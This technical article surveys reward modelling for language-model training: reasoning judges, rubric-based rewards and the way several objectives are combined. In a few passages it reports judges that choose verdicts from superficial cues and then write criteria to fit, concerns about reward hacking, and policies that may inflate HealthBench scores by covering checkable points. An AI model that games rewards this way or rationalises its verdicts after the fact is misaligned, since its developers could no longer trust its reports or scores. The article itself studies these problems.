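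RM-R1's gains were largest on tasks where solving the problem should help it judge the answers. On the maths questions in RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors behind a polished style, it scored 91.8%, against 73% for the previous best. Scalar models remained ahead on RewardBench, with 95.1% to RM-R1's 91.4%. They also did better at small sizes, where an 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 77.5% and the better 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge averaged 73.9%.

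J1 also uses reinforcement learning, to encourage a prompted judge to think before it decides. Its developers reported that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.7% on RewardBench and 73.4% on RM-Bench, as listed in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The better of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges scored 85.2% and 70.2%. J1 and RM-R1 started from different base models, so these scores do not show which training method is better.

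### Right verdicts with poor reasons

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and similar judges learn mainly from whether their verdicts match a label. This signal is weaker than in mathematics, where a policy rarely reaches the correct answer by chance, because a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. When the verdict is correct, GRPO makes every token of the judgement more probable, including any false claims in the critique.

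Labels can mislead too. Liu and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user complained that some cryptocurrency prices were out of date. One response said it had no access to live data. The other listed what it called updated real-time prices, and the benchmark labelled it the winner. DeepSeek-GRM scored the first response higher, 7 to 5, which counts as an error and would have received a reward of −1 in training. Its critique was also flawed, because it credited the second response with accurate prices, which the judge could not check.

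*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* measures how far a judge's reasoning and verdict can diverge. The judges write a list of criteria, name the better response on each one (or call a tie), and then give a final verdict. The researchers tested them on HelpSteer3 examples where people had explained their preferences. Process consistency measures how well the judge's criteria match those in the human explanations. Accuracy on single criteria measures how often the judge was right on the matching criteria.

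| Training | Final verdict | Process consistency | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Plus rewards for correct verdicts | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without the single-criterion judge | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training on verdicts alone raised verdict accuracy by about two points but lowered both measures of the judge's reasoning. The researchers think this happens because the judge learns to pick a winner from superficial cues, such as length or style, and then writes criteria to fit that choice.

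### Two remedies in STEP-GRM

STEP-GRM, the method that the same paper proposes, adds two kinds of guidance to the reward for a correct verdict. The first teaches the judge which criteria to consider. The judge writes its evaluation as usual, without help. The same model then reads that evaluation again with a good reference rubric in its prompt, and training compares the probability of each token with and without the rubric:

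gap = log(probability with rubric) − log(probability without rubric)

An additional training term gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on this gap. The weight is 0.5 if the rubric makes no difference, about 0.88 for a gap of 0.4 and about 0.12 for a gap of −0.4, so the judge learns most from its own choices that the rubric supports. It receives no reference rubric after training.

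The second remedy checks the verdict on each criterion. A separate 4-billion-parameter model sees the request, the two responses and one criterion, and answers "first", "second" or "tie". It does not see the other criteria or the judge's final verdict, so it cannot simply agree with them. The researchers froze this model before the reinforcement learning began. The full reward is:

reward = correct verdict (0 or 1) + share of criteria on which the two agree + 0.2 × format score

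Suppose that, of the two answers about a feverish child, the label favours the first, which has the right dose, over the second, which puts the warning signs at the top. A judge that decided in advance might favour the first answer on all three of its criteria, which are correct dose, early warning signs and plain language. If the frozen model answers "first", "second" and "tie" on these criteria, the judge agrees with it on one of the three and earns a reward of about 1.53, assuming a full format score. A judge that instead credited the second answer for its early warning signs and called a tie on language would reach the same verdict and earn 2.2.

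Each remedy mostly affects its own target. Without the reference rubrics, process consistency is 28.76, lower than after fine-tuning alone. Without the frozen model, accuracy on single criteria is 56.45. The full method improves on fine-tuning in all three columns, but its process consistency is only 35.25, so the judge's criteria still differ greatly from those in the human explanations.

Qwen3.5-Plus, a language model, computed these process measures and turned the free-form human explanations into the reference evaluations. Another Qwen3.5 model wrote the evaluations used for the initial fine-tuning and for training the frozen model. A shared style could therefore favour judges that stay close to those evaluations, and some of the measured decline under verdict-only training may come from judges drifting away from that style.

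The researchers also tested whether STEP-GRM helps to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reward model first picks a better and a worse response to each prompt, and DPO then makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
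| Skywork scalar model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM, a generative judge | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| STEP-GRM, 4 billion parameters | 53.3 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion parameters | 56.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 |

The larger STEP-GRM judge gave the best result on each measure, but it beat the scalar model by only 0.6 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. The test also leaves out the most useful comparison, a policy trained with the verdict-only judge, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning.

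### Learning from human critiques

EnGRICH takes its standard for good reasoning from people. In its training set, 12,000 pairs come with a human critique and 48,000 have only a label. Li and colleagues use the human critiques to train a helper, MetaCritic, with two parts. One part writes the key points that a good critique of the pair should cover. The other compares the judge's critique with those points and marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. A score called Keypoint-F1 combines the counts:

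Keypoint-F1 = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that matches four points and omits the fifth scores 8/9, or 0.89. If it gets the fifth point wrong instead, it scores 8/10, or 0.80.

Li and colleagues give a judgement with the wrong verdict a reward of 0, however good its critique. A correct one earns 1 plus a weighted Keypoint-F1, and badly formatted output earns −1. They give no credit for the reasoning behind wrong verdicts because they expect that doing so would invite reward hacking. STEP-GRM's formula does give such credit, so a wrong verdict with full agreement on the criteria earns 1.2, the same as a correct verdict with no agreement.

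Their rule leaves the judge nothing to learn from when every judgement in a group is wrong, so EnGRICH picks one at random and has the judge rewrite it, showing it the key points and their marks but not the correct verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the old one.

Most pairs have no human critique, so the part of MetaCritic that writes key points has to generalize beyond its original examples. It keeps training alongside the judge. On pairs with only a label, it gets a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher against its key points than critiques with wrong ones. The training signal still depends on verdicts, but it now passes through a model that was first trained on human critiques.

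Across the seven benchmarks, EnGRICH averaged 69.2% with Qwen3-4B and 70.3% with Gemma3-12B, about three points above verdict-only training in each case. To check the reasoning, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare the judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. With the Gemma judge, 17.1% of correct verdicts were based on an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when they removed only the Keypoint-F1 reward. This supports STEP-GRM's finding with an evaluator from a different company, though that evaluator is also a language model.

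EnGRICH's policy test includes the comparison that STEP-GRM's lacks. EnGRICH trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO for 100 steps, using different Gemma-based judges for the reward.

| Judge used in training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdict-only judge | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
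| EnGRICH judge | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

IFEval is the most informative of the three because a program checks whether the policy followed instructions such as a word limit. Training with the verdict-only judge made the policy slightly worse at following such instructions, while training with EnGRICH made it better. The test covered only one small policy after a short run, but it gives more direct evidence than the DPO test that supervising the reasoning improves the reward.

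### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

Written reasoning is slow, and a judge may not need it for easy cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, which first produces five quick answers in parallel. If at least four agree, it returns the shared answer. Otherwise it writes several reasoned answers, and a small scoring model picks the best.

On the MATH dataset, 58% of the problems needed no written reasoning. The paper's text claims that skipping it cut the average time by 62% and computation by 49%, but its table shows smaller savings. E-GRM took 2.2 seconds per problem, 35% less than the 3.4 seconds the same system took with reasoning on every problem, and computation fell by a third. Accuracy was higher with selective reasoning, at 78.4% against 75.2%, which the researchers attribute to errors that models make when they reason at length about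 simple problems.

These savings are on mathematics problems, where agreement among quick answers is a reasonable sign that a problem is easy. When E-GRM compares two responses, five quick verdicts could also agree because the judge is biased towards the longer response or the one that comes first. E-GRM would then skip the reasoning that might have corrected that bias.

E-GRM and RM-R1 are almost equally accurate judges. At 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, E-GRM scored 85.3%, 88.4% and 91.5% on RewardBench, while the RM-R1 judges built from chat models of those sizes scored 85.2%, 88.2% and 91.4%. Xue and colleagues left RM-R1 out of their results tables, so their paper does not show what selective reasoning adds to a judge that is already this accurate.

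## How do rubrics supply rewards where no answer can be checked?

DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria each time it judges, so the standard can change from one judgement to the next. A developer can instead choose a rubric for each prompt before training. Every response to that prompt is then judged by the same criteria, which people can read and correct.

### Marking criteria and adding up the weights

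The usual procedure has three steps:

1. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for the prompt and gives each criterion a weight.
2. A judge reads a response and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the response meets it.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the total weight.

Here is a possible rubric for the question about the two-year-old with a fever. Response A is accurate but makes the warning signs hard to find, and response B opens with them but gives a wrong dose.

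| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dose it gives is correct | 5 | Yes | No |
| The warning signs come first | 3 | No | Yes |
| The language is plain | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| It says when to take her temperature again | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |

These marks show where each response lost points, which a scalar reward model's scores do not. If 0.55 seems too high for a response with a wrong dose, raising the first criterion's weight from 5 to 10 changes the rewards to 12/16 (0.75) and 6/16 (0.38) without retraining a reward model.

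Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is a special case of this formula, in which the rubric's only criterion is a match with the known answer and its weight is 1.

A weighted sum can fail to enforce criteria that ought to be requirements. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to treat a response as invalid if it misses an "essential" criterion, but the sum only subtracts that criterion's weight. One of their published rubrics is for a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 over the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. Stating the safe dose is worth 5 of the 22 positive points. A response that recommended all 780 at once could still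 collect 11 points for the right formula, the working and the patient's data.

### One rating for the whole list

The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric, including the weights, and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and call the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

Giving each response a single rating takes less compute than marking every criterion separately. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average and training draws 16 responses per prompt, so separate marking takes about 120 judgements per prompt, while single ratings take 16. With a single rating, the judge can also give the 780-milliequivalent answer a 1, whatever else the answer gets right. But the developer loses some control, because the weights only guide the judge and the developer can't predict how much changing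 a weight from 5 to 10 will affect the rating.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with only pretraining, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics after reading a reference answer to each question. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge during training.

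They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health prompts for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out its scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, a language model marks each one as met or not, and every conversation counts equally in the final average. Gunjal and colleagues used a subset of 1,000 prompts, HealthBench-1k. For science they used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The first version of the paper gives these scores, in per cent:

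| Reward used in training | HealthBench-1k | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.18 | 30.30 |
| None (official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 23.59 | 35.98 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.89 | 34.09 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.55 | 37.75 |
| Four generic criteria, summed | 24.72 | 34.85 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, summed | 25.59 | 33.33 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, summed | 29.79 | 30.30 |
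| o3-mini's rubrics, single rating | 31.07 | 38.64 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, single rating | 31.94 | 36.62 |

The best rubric reward scored 31.94% on HealthBench-1k and the plain rating scored 24.89%. This difference of about 7 points is the "28% relative improvement" that Scale's web page still advertises. Gunjal and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and the version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference reports a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. The first version had reported 13% on GPQA Diamond. That figure was uncertain because the best rubric policy's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points over four runs, nearly as large as its 4.5-point lead over the plain rating.

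The plain rating is also a weak baseline, because its judge never had the reference answers, while the models that wrote the rubrics did. When the judge had the reference answer but no rubric, the policy reached 31.55%, only 0.4 points behind the best rubric reward. Most of the 7-point gap could therefore come from the information in the reference answers, which the rubric is one way of passing to the judge.

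Another experiment in the paper measured how much the reference answers contribute, this time training policies on HealthBench prompts outside the test subset. The policy scored 35.9% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers and 32.4% when it wrote them without. Among the rubrics written without references, GPT-4o's did best, at 34.2%, while those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a far smaller model, gave 31.9%. Access to a good answer therefore mattered more than the size of the rubric writer.

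### Which parts of a rubric matter

Rubric criteria have to fit the prompt. Training on a generic rubric, which graded whether a response was correct, complete, concise and helpful, worked no better than training on a plain rating.

Broader rubrics also help. In a further set of runs, policies scored 34.9% with only the essential criteria and 37.2% with the full rubrics. They scored slightly higher, at 38.8%, without the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional, so the weights did little for these policies.

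Single ratings beat sums on HealthBench with both sets of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues think this is because a judge can balance the criteria differently for each prompt, whereas their sums used the same weights for every prompt. Badly worded criteria may have contributed too. About 13% of the medical criteria are "pitfalls", meant to catch common mistakes. The summed reward gives a pitfall a positive weight of 0.8 because it is supposed to describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. But the pitfall in the acidosis rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so a judge that takes it literally gives credit for leaving the risks out. A judge that sees the whole rubric can infer from the label "pitfall" that the omission is a fault.

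The paper also claims that rubrics help weaker judges most, but its evidence is uneven. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, rubrics raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The score rose from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, and from 25.4% to 26.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one.

### Writing rubrics from contrasts

Specialists can write rubrics that fit each question closely. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that, in tests, human-written rubrics for the specific question identified the better response more accurately than coarser ones did. But the time of specialists such as physicians is expensive, and training needs tens of thousands of rubrics.

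Preference data is a cheaper source of rubrics, since each pair already contains a better and a worse response. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the prompt, both responses and the label showing which was preferred, then asks why that response is better. The model writes "hard rules", which are explicit demands in the prompt, and "principles", which are more general qualities such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone. The same model then judges the pair using its rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label.

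They then fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, because new prompts come without labelled responses. The other learns to compare two responses using that rubric. The two models together form Rubric-RM, which appeared as RubricRM in the STEP-GRM comparison.

In one example of how hard rules help, a user asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. One response is a single paragraph. The other is richer but exceeds the limit and digresses into a multiple-choice question. Two other judges preferred the longer response, and one wrongly stated that both were within the limit. Rubric-RM, which had the limit in its list of hard rules, chose the single paragraph.

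Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% across ten sets of comparisons, while the better 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge averaged 61.7% and an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics averaged 57.7%. Many of these tests concern following instructions, where hard rules should help most.

Training on rubrics raised the judge's accuracy on HealthBench comparisons from 51.8% to 68.3%, but the policy trained with that judge improved much less. When Liu and colleagues used the judge to pick the preferred responses for DPO, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6% to 23.8%. With RM-R1 as the judge, it reached 22.7%.

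The filter only confirms that a rubric reproduces a label, which is easy when the model writing the rubric was given the label. If the better response happened to use bullet points, a rubric that says "uses bullet points" could pass. For the medical questions, the labels came from two existing scalar reward models, not clinicians. Those models ranked responses from several language models, so the medical rubrics describe whatever the reward models scored highly.

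*CDRRM* (2026) also contrasts responses before writing a rubric, and reports that little training data is enough. With 3,000 examples each for the rubric writer and the judge, its 14-billion-parameter version averaged 88.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge.

### Training the writer with the judge, and breaking ties

In OpenRubrics, the rubric writer and the judge learn from fixed examples, so neither adapts to the other. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains them alternately by reinforcement learning on pairs of responses where the preferred one is known. The same preference labels can train both, since a useful rubric leads the judge to the preferred response if the judge applies it correctly.

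The method also deals with ties, where different responses get equal rewards, as often happens when a judge marks each criterion yes or no. In the rubric for the feverish child, a response that meets only the dose criterion earns 5/11, and so does one that gets the dose wrong but puts the warning signs first and uses plain language. GRPO then gives both responses the same advantage.

RUBRIC-ARROW replaces the yes or no with a probability. Suppose two responses both meet the first and third criteria of that rubric, so that each would earn 7/11. The judge may be surer about one than the other:

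| Criterion | Weight | Chance that response C meets it | Chance that response D meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Warning signs first | 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Plain language | 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| When to check again | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward | | 7.25/11 ≈ 0.66 | 5.8/11 ≈ 0.53 |

The tie is gone, provided that the judge's confidence is related to quality. If the judge reasoned before marking, that would undo much of this by pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

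### RubricHub

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses ties by making the rubrics harder to satisfy. Its dataset has about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following, and the medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, independently draft criteria with a sample response in view, which keeps the criteria relevant. A further step merges their drafts. A model then compares two of the best responses and adds criteria that only an exceptional answer would meet. For example, it supplements a check such as "Is the code correct?" with one that covers unusual inputs and running time.

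Li and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.1 wrote six responses to each prompt in a sample, and they fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response if it earned more than 60% of the available points. The second stage was reinforcement learning, run separately for each subject area, with the weighted sum as the reward. A program checked criteria such as word counts, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B graded the rest.

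| Model | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 22.8 | 50.3 | 38.8 | 49.5 |
| Official Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 46.7 | 70.2 | 51.1 | 85.6 |
| Base plus fine-tuning | 44.4 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 80.0 |
| Base plus reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 79.5 | 58.4 | 85.0 |
| Base plus both | 69.3 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 | – |

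Rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 22.8 to 69.3, but it started from a model that had not been trained to answer questions. The official Qwen3-14B, which its developer had trained to do so, scored 46.7. Rubric training therefore beat the developer's training by 22.6 points, about half of the full 46.5-point gain.

Much of the improvement can be had with a single step. Reinforcement learning reached 60.9 on HealthBench with rubrics that GPT-5.1 alone wrote in one step, and the pipeline's other steps together added 5.3 points. The content of the rubrics still matters. Li and colleagues trained twice on the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, scoring 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with new ones from their own pipeline.

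### How much comes from the likeness between training and test?

RubricHub's training reward closely resembles HealthBench's scoring. Both use long lists of weighted criteria for each question, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not. Li and colleagues also told their rubric writers to use weights from −10 to 10, the same range as HealthBench. A policy could score well on HealthBench by learning to cover as many checkable points as possible, whether or not its answers serve patients better.

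The researchers also used HealthBench results to make design choices. They dropped criteria with negative weights because the policy scored 66.2 without them and 63.2 with them, and they compared candidate graders on the same benchmark. Such choices tend to raise scores on the benchmark used to make them.

The likeness can't be the whole explanation, because the rubric-trained policies also gained on other tests. GPQA Diamond has known answers and a program checks IFEval, so neither gives a response credit for resembling a rubric. The policies still beat the official model by 7.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 7.0 on IFEval. They led by 23.2 points on IFBench, which also tests instruction following, and by 53.4 on the chat requests of Arena-Hard V2. Likeness may still explain part of the gain in medicine, where the trained model led by 22.6 points on HealthBench but only 13.0 on LLMEval-Med.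 The two benchmarks use different scales, though, so this comparison is loose.

GPT-5 was 27 points ahead of the trained model on GPQA Diamond but 2 points behind it on HealthBench. Medical knowledge differs from graduate science, but such a large difference between the two results suggests that HealthBench scores depend heavily on how a response is put together.

A high HealthBench score does not necessarily mean that a model answers like a doctor. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that the human-written responses supplied with HealthBench do not score highly under HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics. Consistent with this, Gunjal and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that fine-tuning on expert answers gave a HealthBench score of 20.4%, lower than the 23.9% from training on plain ratings. Physicians may list things in a rubric that they would leave out of a reply to a worried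 parent.

Li and colleagues compared their graders with people across 940 criteria. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter grader and between 0.74 and 0.80 for the larger ones. These results support using the graders to mark individual criteria, but the comparison didn't test whether answers that meet the criteria are good medical advice. That would take something like a blind comparison by physicians.

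### Rubrics for software agents

Rubrics can also help where a program checks the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues that they complement verifiable rewards, because a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind an answer. This score leaves out the most for agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps.

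A software agent, for example, reads files, edits code and runs commands to fix a reported bug, and a test suite can then check the fix. If the tests pass, an agent that opened the wrong file ten times gets the same reward as one that went straight to the fault. An agent that worked carefully but made one mistake at the end gets no reward if that mistake makes the tests fail.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to choose better examples for fine-tuning. At each step the agent proposes several actions, and a judge scores each one on four equally weighted criteria: whether it follows a sensible workflow, how much useful information it should yield, whether it uses what the agent has already found, and whether it avoids errors and loops. The agent then carries out the highest-scoring action. In a second version, the judge compares blocks of several steps,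 together with their results. In both versions, an attempt becomes a training example only if its final code passes the tests.

The researchers, working at ByteDance, collected 500 such attempts for each method. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on them and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| How the training examples were chosen | Problems solved |
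|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, and the best of 3 actions at each step | 39.3% |
| Tests, and the best of 5 actions at each step | 42.6% |
| Tests, and the best of 3 blocks of 7 steps | 40.2% |
| Tests, and the best of 3 blocks of 5 steps | 40.5% |

Choosing the best of five actions also shortened the average attempt from 35.2 steps to 32.0 and cut the share of attempts with an avoidable error, such as opening a file that does not exist, from 32.7% to 27.8%.

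The rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the judge also saw the correct fix and could steer the agent towards the files that needed changing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this access helped the judge to favour actions that made real progress. Their main comparison doesn't include a judge that saw the fix without a rubric, so it cannot separate the effect of the rubric from that of seeing the fix.

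The researchers also tried the method on a stronger agent, which solved 48.0% of the 500 problems before this training, compared with 43% for the judge model. Fine-tuning on attempts selected by tests alone lowered the agent's score to 46.8%, while selecting with the rubric as well raised it to 50.6%. The researchers conclude that a judge can be useful even if it is a weaker programmer than the agent it judges. However, the gain was 13 problems, and they attribute the drop of 6 in the other run to ordinary fluctuation.

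Huang and colleagues left the use of such scores in reinforcement learning to future work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses them this way to reward the agent's process, with a separate rubric for each bug. The criteria can name the relevant files or functions and the kind of edit to expect. They can also penalise unproductive repeated checks or limit the number of steps. Writing such specific criteria requires some idea of where the fix lies, which is easy to get from an accepted solution but much harder for a bug that nobody has fixed.

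## How are several objectives put into one reward?

A rubric reduces several judgements to one number by adding up weights. Developers face the same step when the scores come from separate sources, such as a model that rates helpfulness, a model that rates safety and a program that counts tokens. Each response then has a vector of rewards, which is a list with one score per objective, but the optimiser still needs a single number. Scalarisation is any rule that turns the list into that number. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

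reward = w1 × score1 + w2 × score2 + … + wn × scoren

The weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1.

Three possible responses to a risky question are enough to compare the main designs:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: a full answer that includes dangerous advice | 1 | 0 |
| B: a cautious, partial answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | 1 |

All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A is more helpful but less safe than B, while C is safer but less helpful than B.

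### Fixed weights

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, response A earns w, response C earns 1 − w, and response B earns 0.45 whatever the weights are. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so B never gets the highest reward. With equal weights, A, B and C earn 0.5, 0.45 and 0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. Training would therefore make the compromise, B, less probable and the two extremes, A and C, more probable.

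On a graph of helpfulness against safety, B lies below the straight line from A to C. A weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the front, so it cannot select B, where the front curves inward. *GaussianPSL* (2025) traces this result to optimisation research from the 1990s.

Other formulas can select a response in the dent. *Divide and Learn* (2026) describes Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far a response falls short of an ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and scores the response by the largest result. The response with the smallest score wins. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, A and C score 0.5 and B scores 0.275, so B wins. The formula does not guarantee that training will find such responses. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, in a small simulated treasure hunt, Chebyshev scalarisation found several,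 but not all, of the solutions that weighted sums missed. It also offers little benefit when the objectives hardly conflict, as *Harmony Harness* (2026) found on a benchmark where one design ended up best on both objectives.

Fixed weights remain in use because they are simple. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, adds four scores:

reward = score1 + α1 × score2 + α2 × score3 + α3 × score4

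Its default sets the three α weights equal, which gave the best results among the ratios its developers tried.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A question about mixing household chemicals calls for more weight on safety than a question about prime numbers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that computes a new set of weights for each prompt:

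reward = g1(prompt) × score1 + … + g19(prompt) × score19

They built it in three steps:

1. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already learned from preference pairs, and fitted a layer on top to predict ratings for 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. Most of these scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.
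3. They trained a small gating network to read the prompt and output 19 weights, using preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula.

The gating network never sees the response, so a policy cannot change the weights by changing what it writes.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Compared with the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The results do not include a version with fixed weights, so some of the gain may come from the additional training data. The researchers also did not test a policy trained with ArmoRM.

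For any single prompt, ArmoRM's reward is still a weighted sum. C gets the highest reward if the network gives safety a weight of 0.9, and A does if it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9, but B doesn't in either case.

More recent work lets the weights change during training. In *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a network computes weights from the prompt, the policy receives them as an input, and training alternates between the two. The network learns partly from target weights calculated from the responses' own scores. For response A, these would be about 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.27 for safety (at a temperature setting of 1). The target weights therefore reflect the trade-off the policy already made, which may not be one that anyone chose.

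### A limit with an adjustable penalty

A developer may want responses to be safe enough and, beyond that point, as helpful as possible. A rule that picks the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.4 excludes A. It then selects B, whose helpfulness score is 0.45, over C, whose score is 0, even though no weights could select B.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from a limit of this kind. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, whose output should be above zero for harmful responses and below zero for safe ones.

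The researchers first wrote the aim as a cost of zero or less for every response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. Training enforces the limit through a penalty:

reward = helpfulness − λ × cost

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as:

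new λ = λ × e^(α × λ × excess cost)

Here α is a learning rate, and the exponential keeps λ above zero. The method also divides by 1 + λ, so a λ of 3 gives a weight of 1/4 to helpfulness and 3/4 to avoiding harm.

At any given moment, then, the policy is training on a weighted sum. With an average safety limit of 0.4, the penalised reward in the example is helpfulness + λ × (safety − 0.4):

| λ | A | B | C |
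|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.20 |

A scores highest when λ is below 1 and C when it is above 1, so B never does. The penalty pushes the policy towards a mixture of A and C.

On average, such a mixture is better than B. A policy that produces A and C equally often averages 0.5 for both helpfulness and safety, compared with B's 0.45 for each, although half of the policy's responses are unsafe. The most helpful policy with an average safety of 0.4 would produce A 60% of the time and C 40%. B is on the Pareto front for single responses but not on the front for policy averages, because a mixture of A and C can beat it on both objectives.

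Limiting the average across responses is different from limiting each response. An average limit suits the amount of computation, since a short response can make up for a long one, but it suits dangerous advice poorly, because refusing one user does not undo the harm to another.

Safe RLHF did far better in practice than this example might suggest. Many prompts have answers that are both helpful and safe, and a developer can set a strict limit on average harm. Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, and the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. The improvement did not come from the penalty alone, because from the second round onwards the training prompts included new ones that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

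Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two aims as well as the adjustable penalty, λ, according to GPT-4's comparisons. In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the final λ has the same optimum. Adjusting λ probably helps because it finds a suitable value without a search, or because λ can change as the policy improves.

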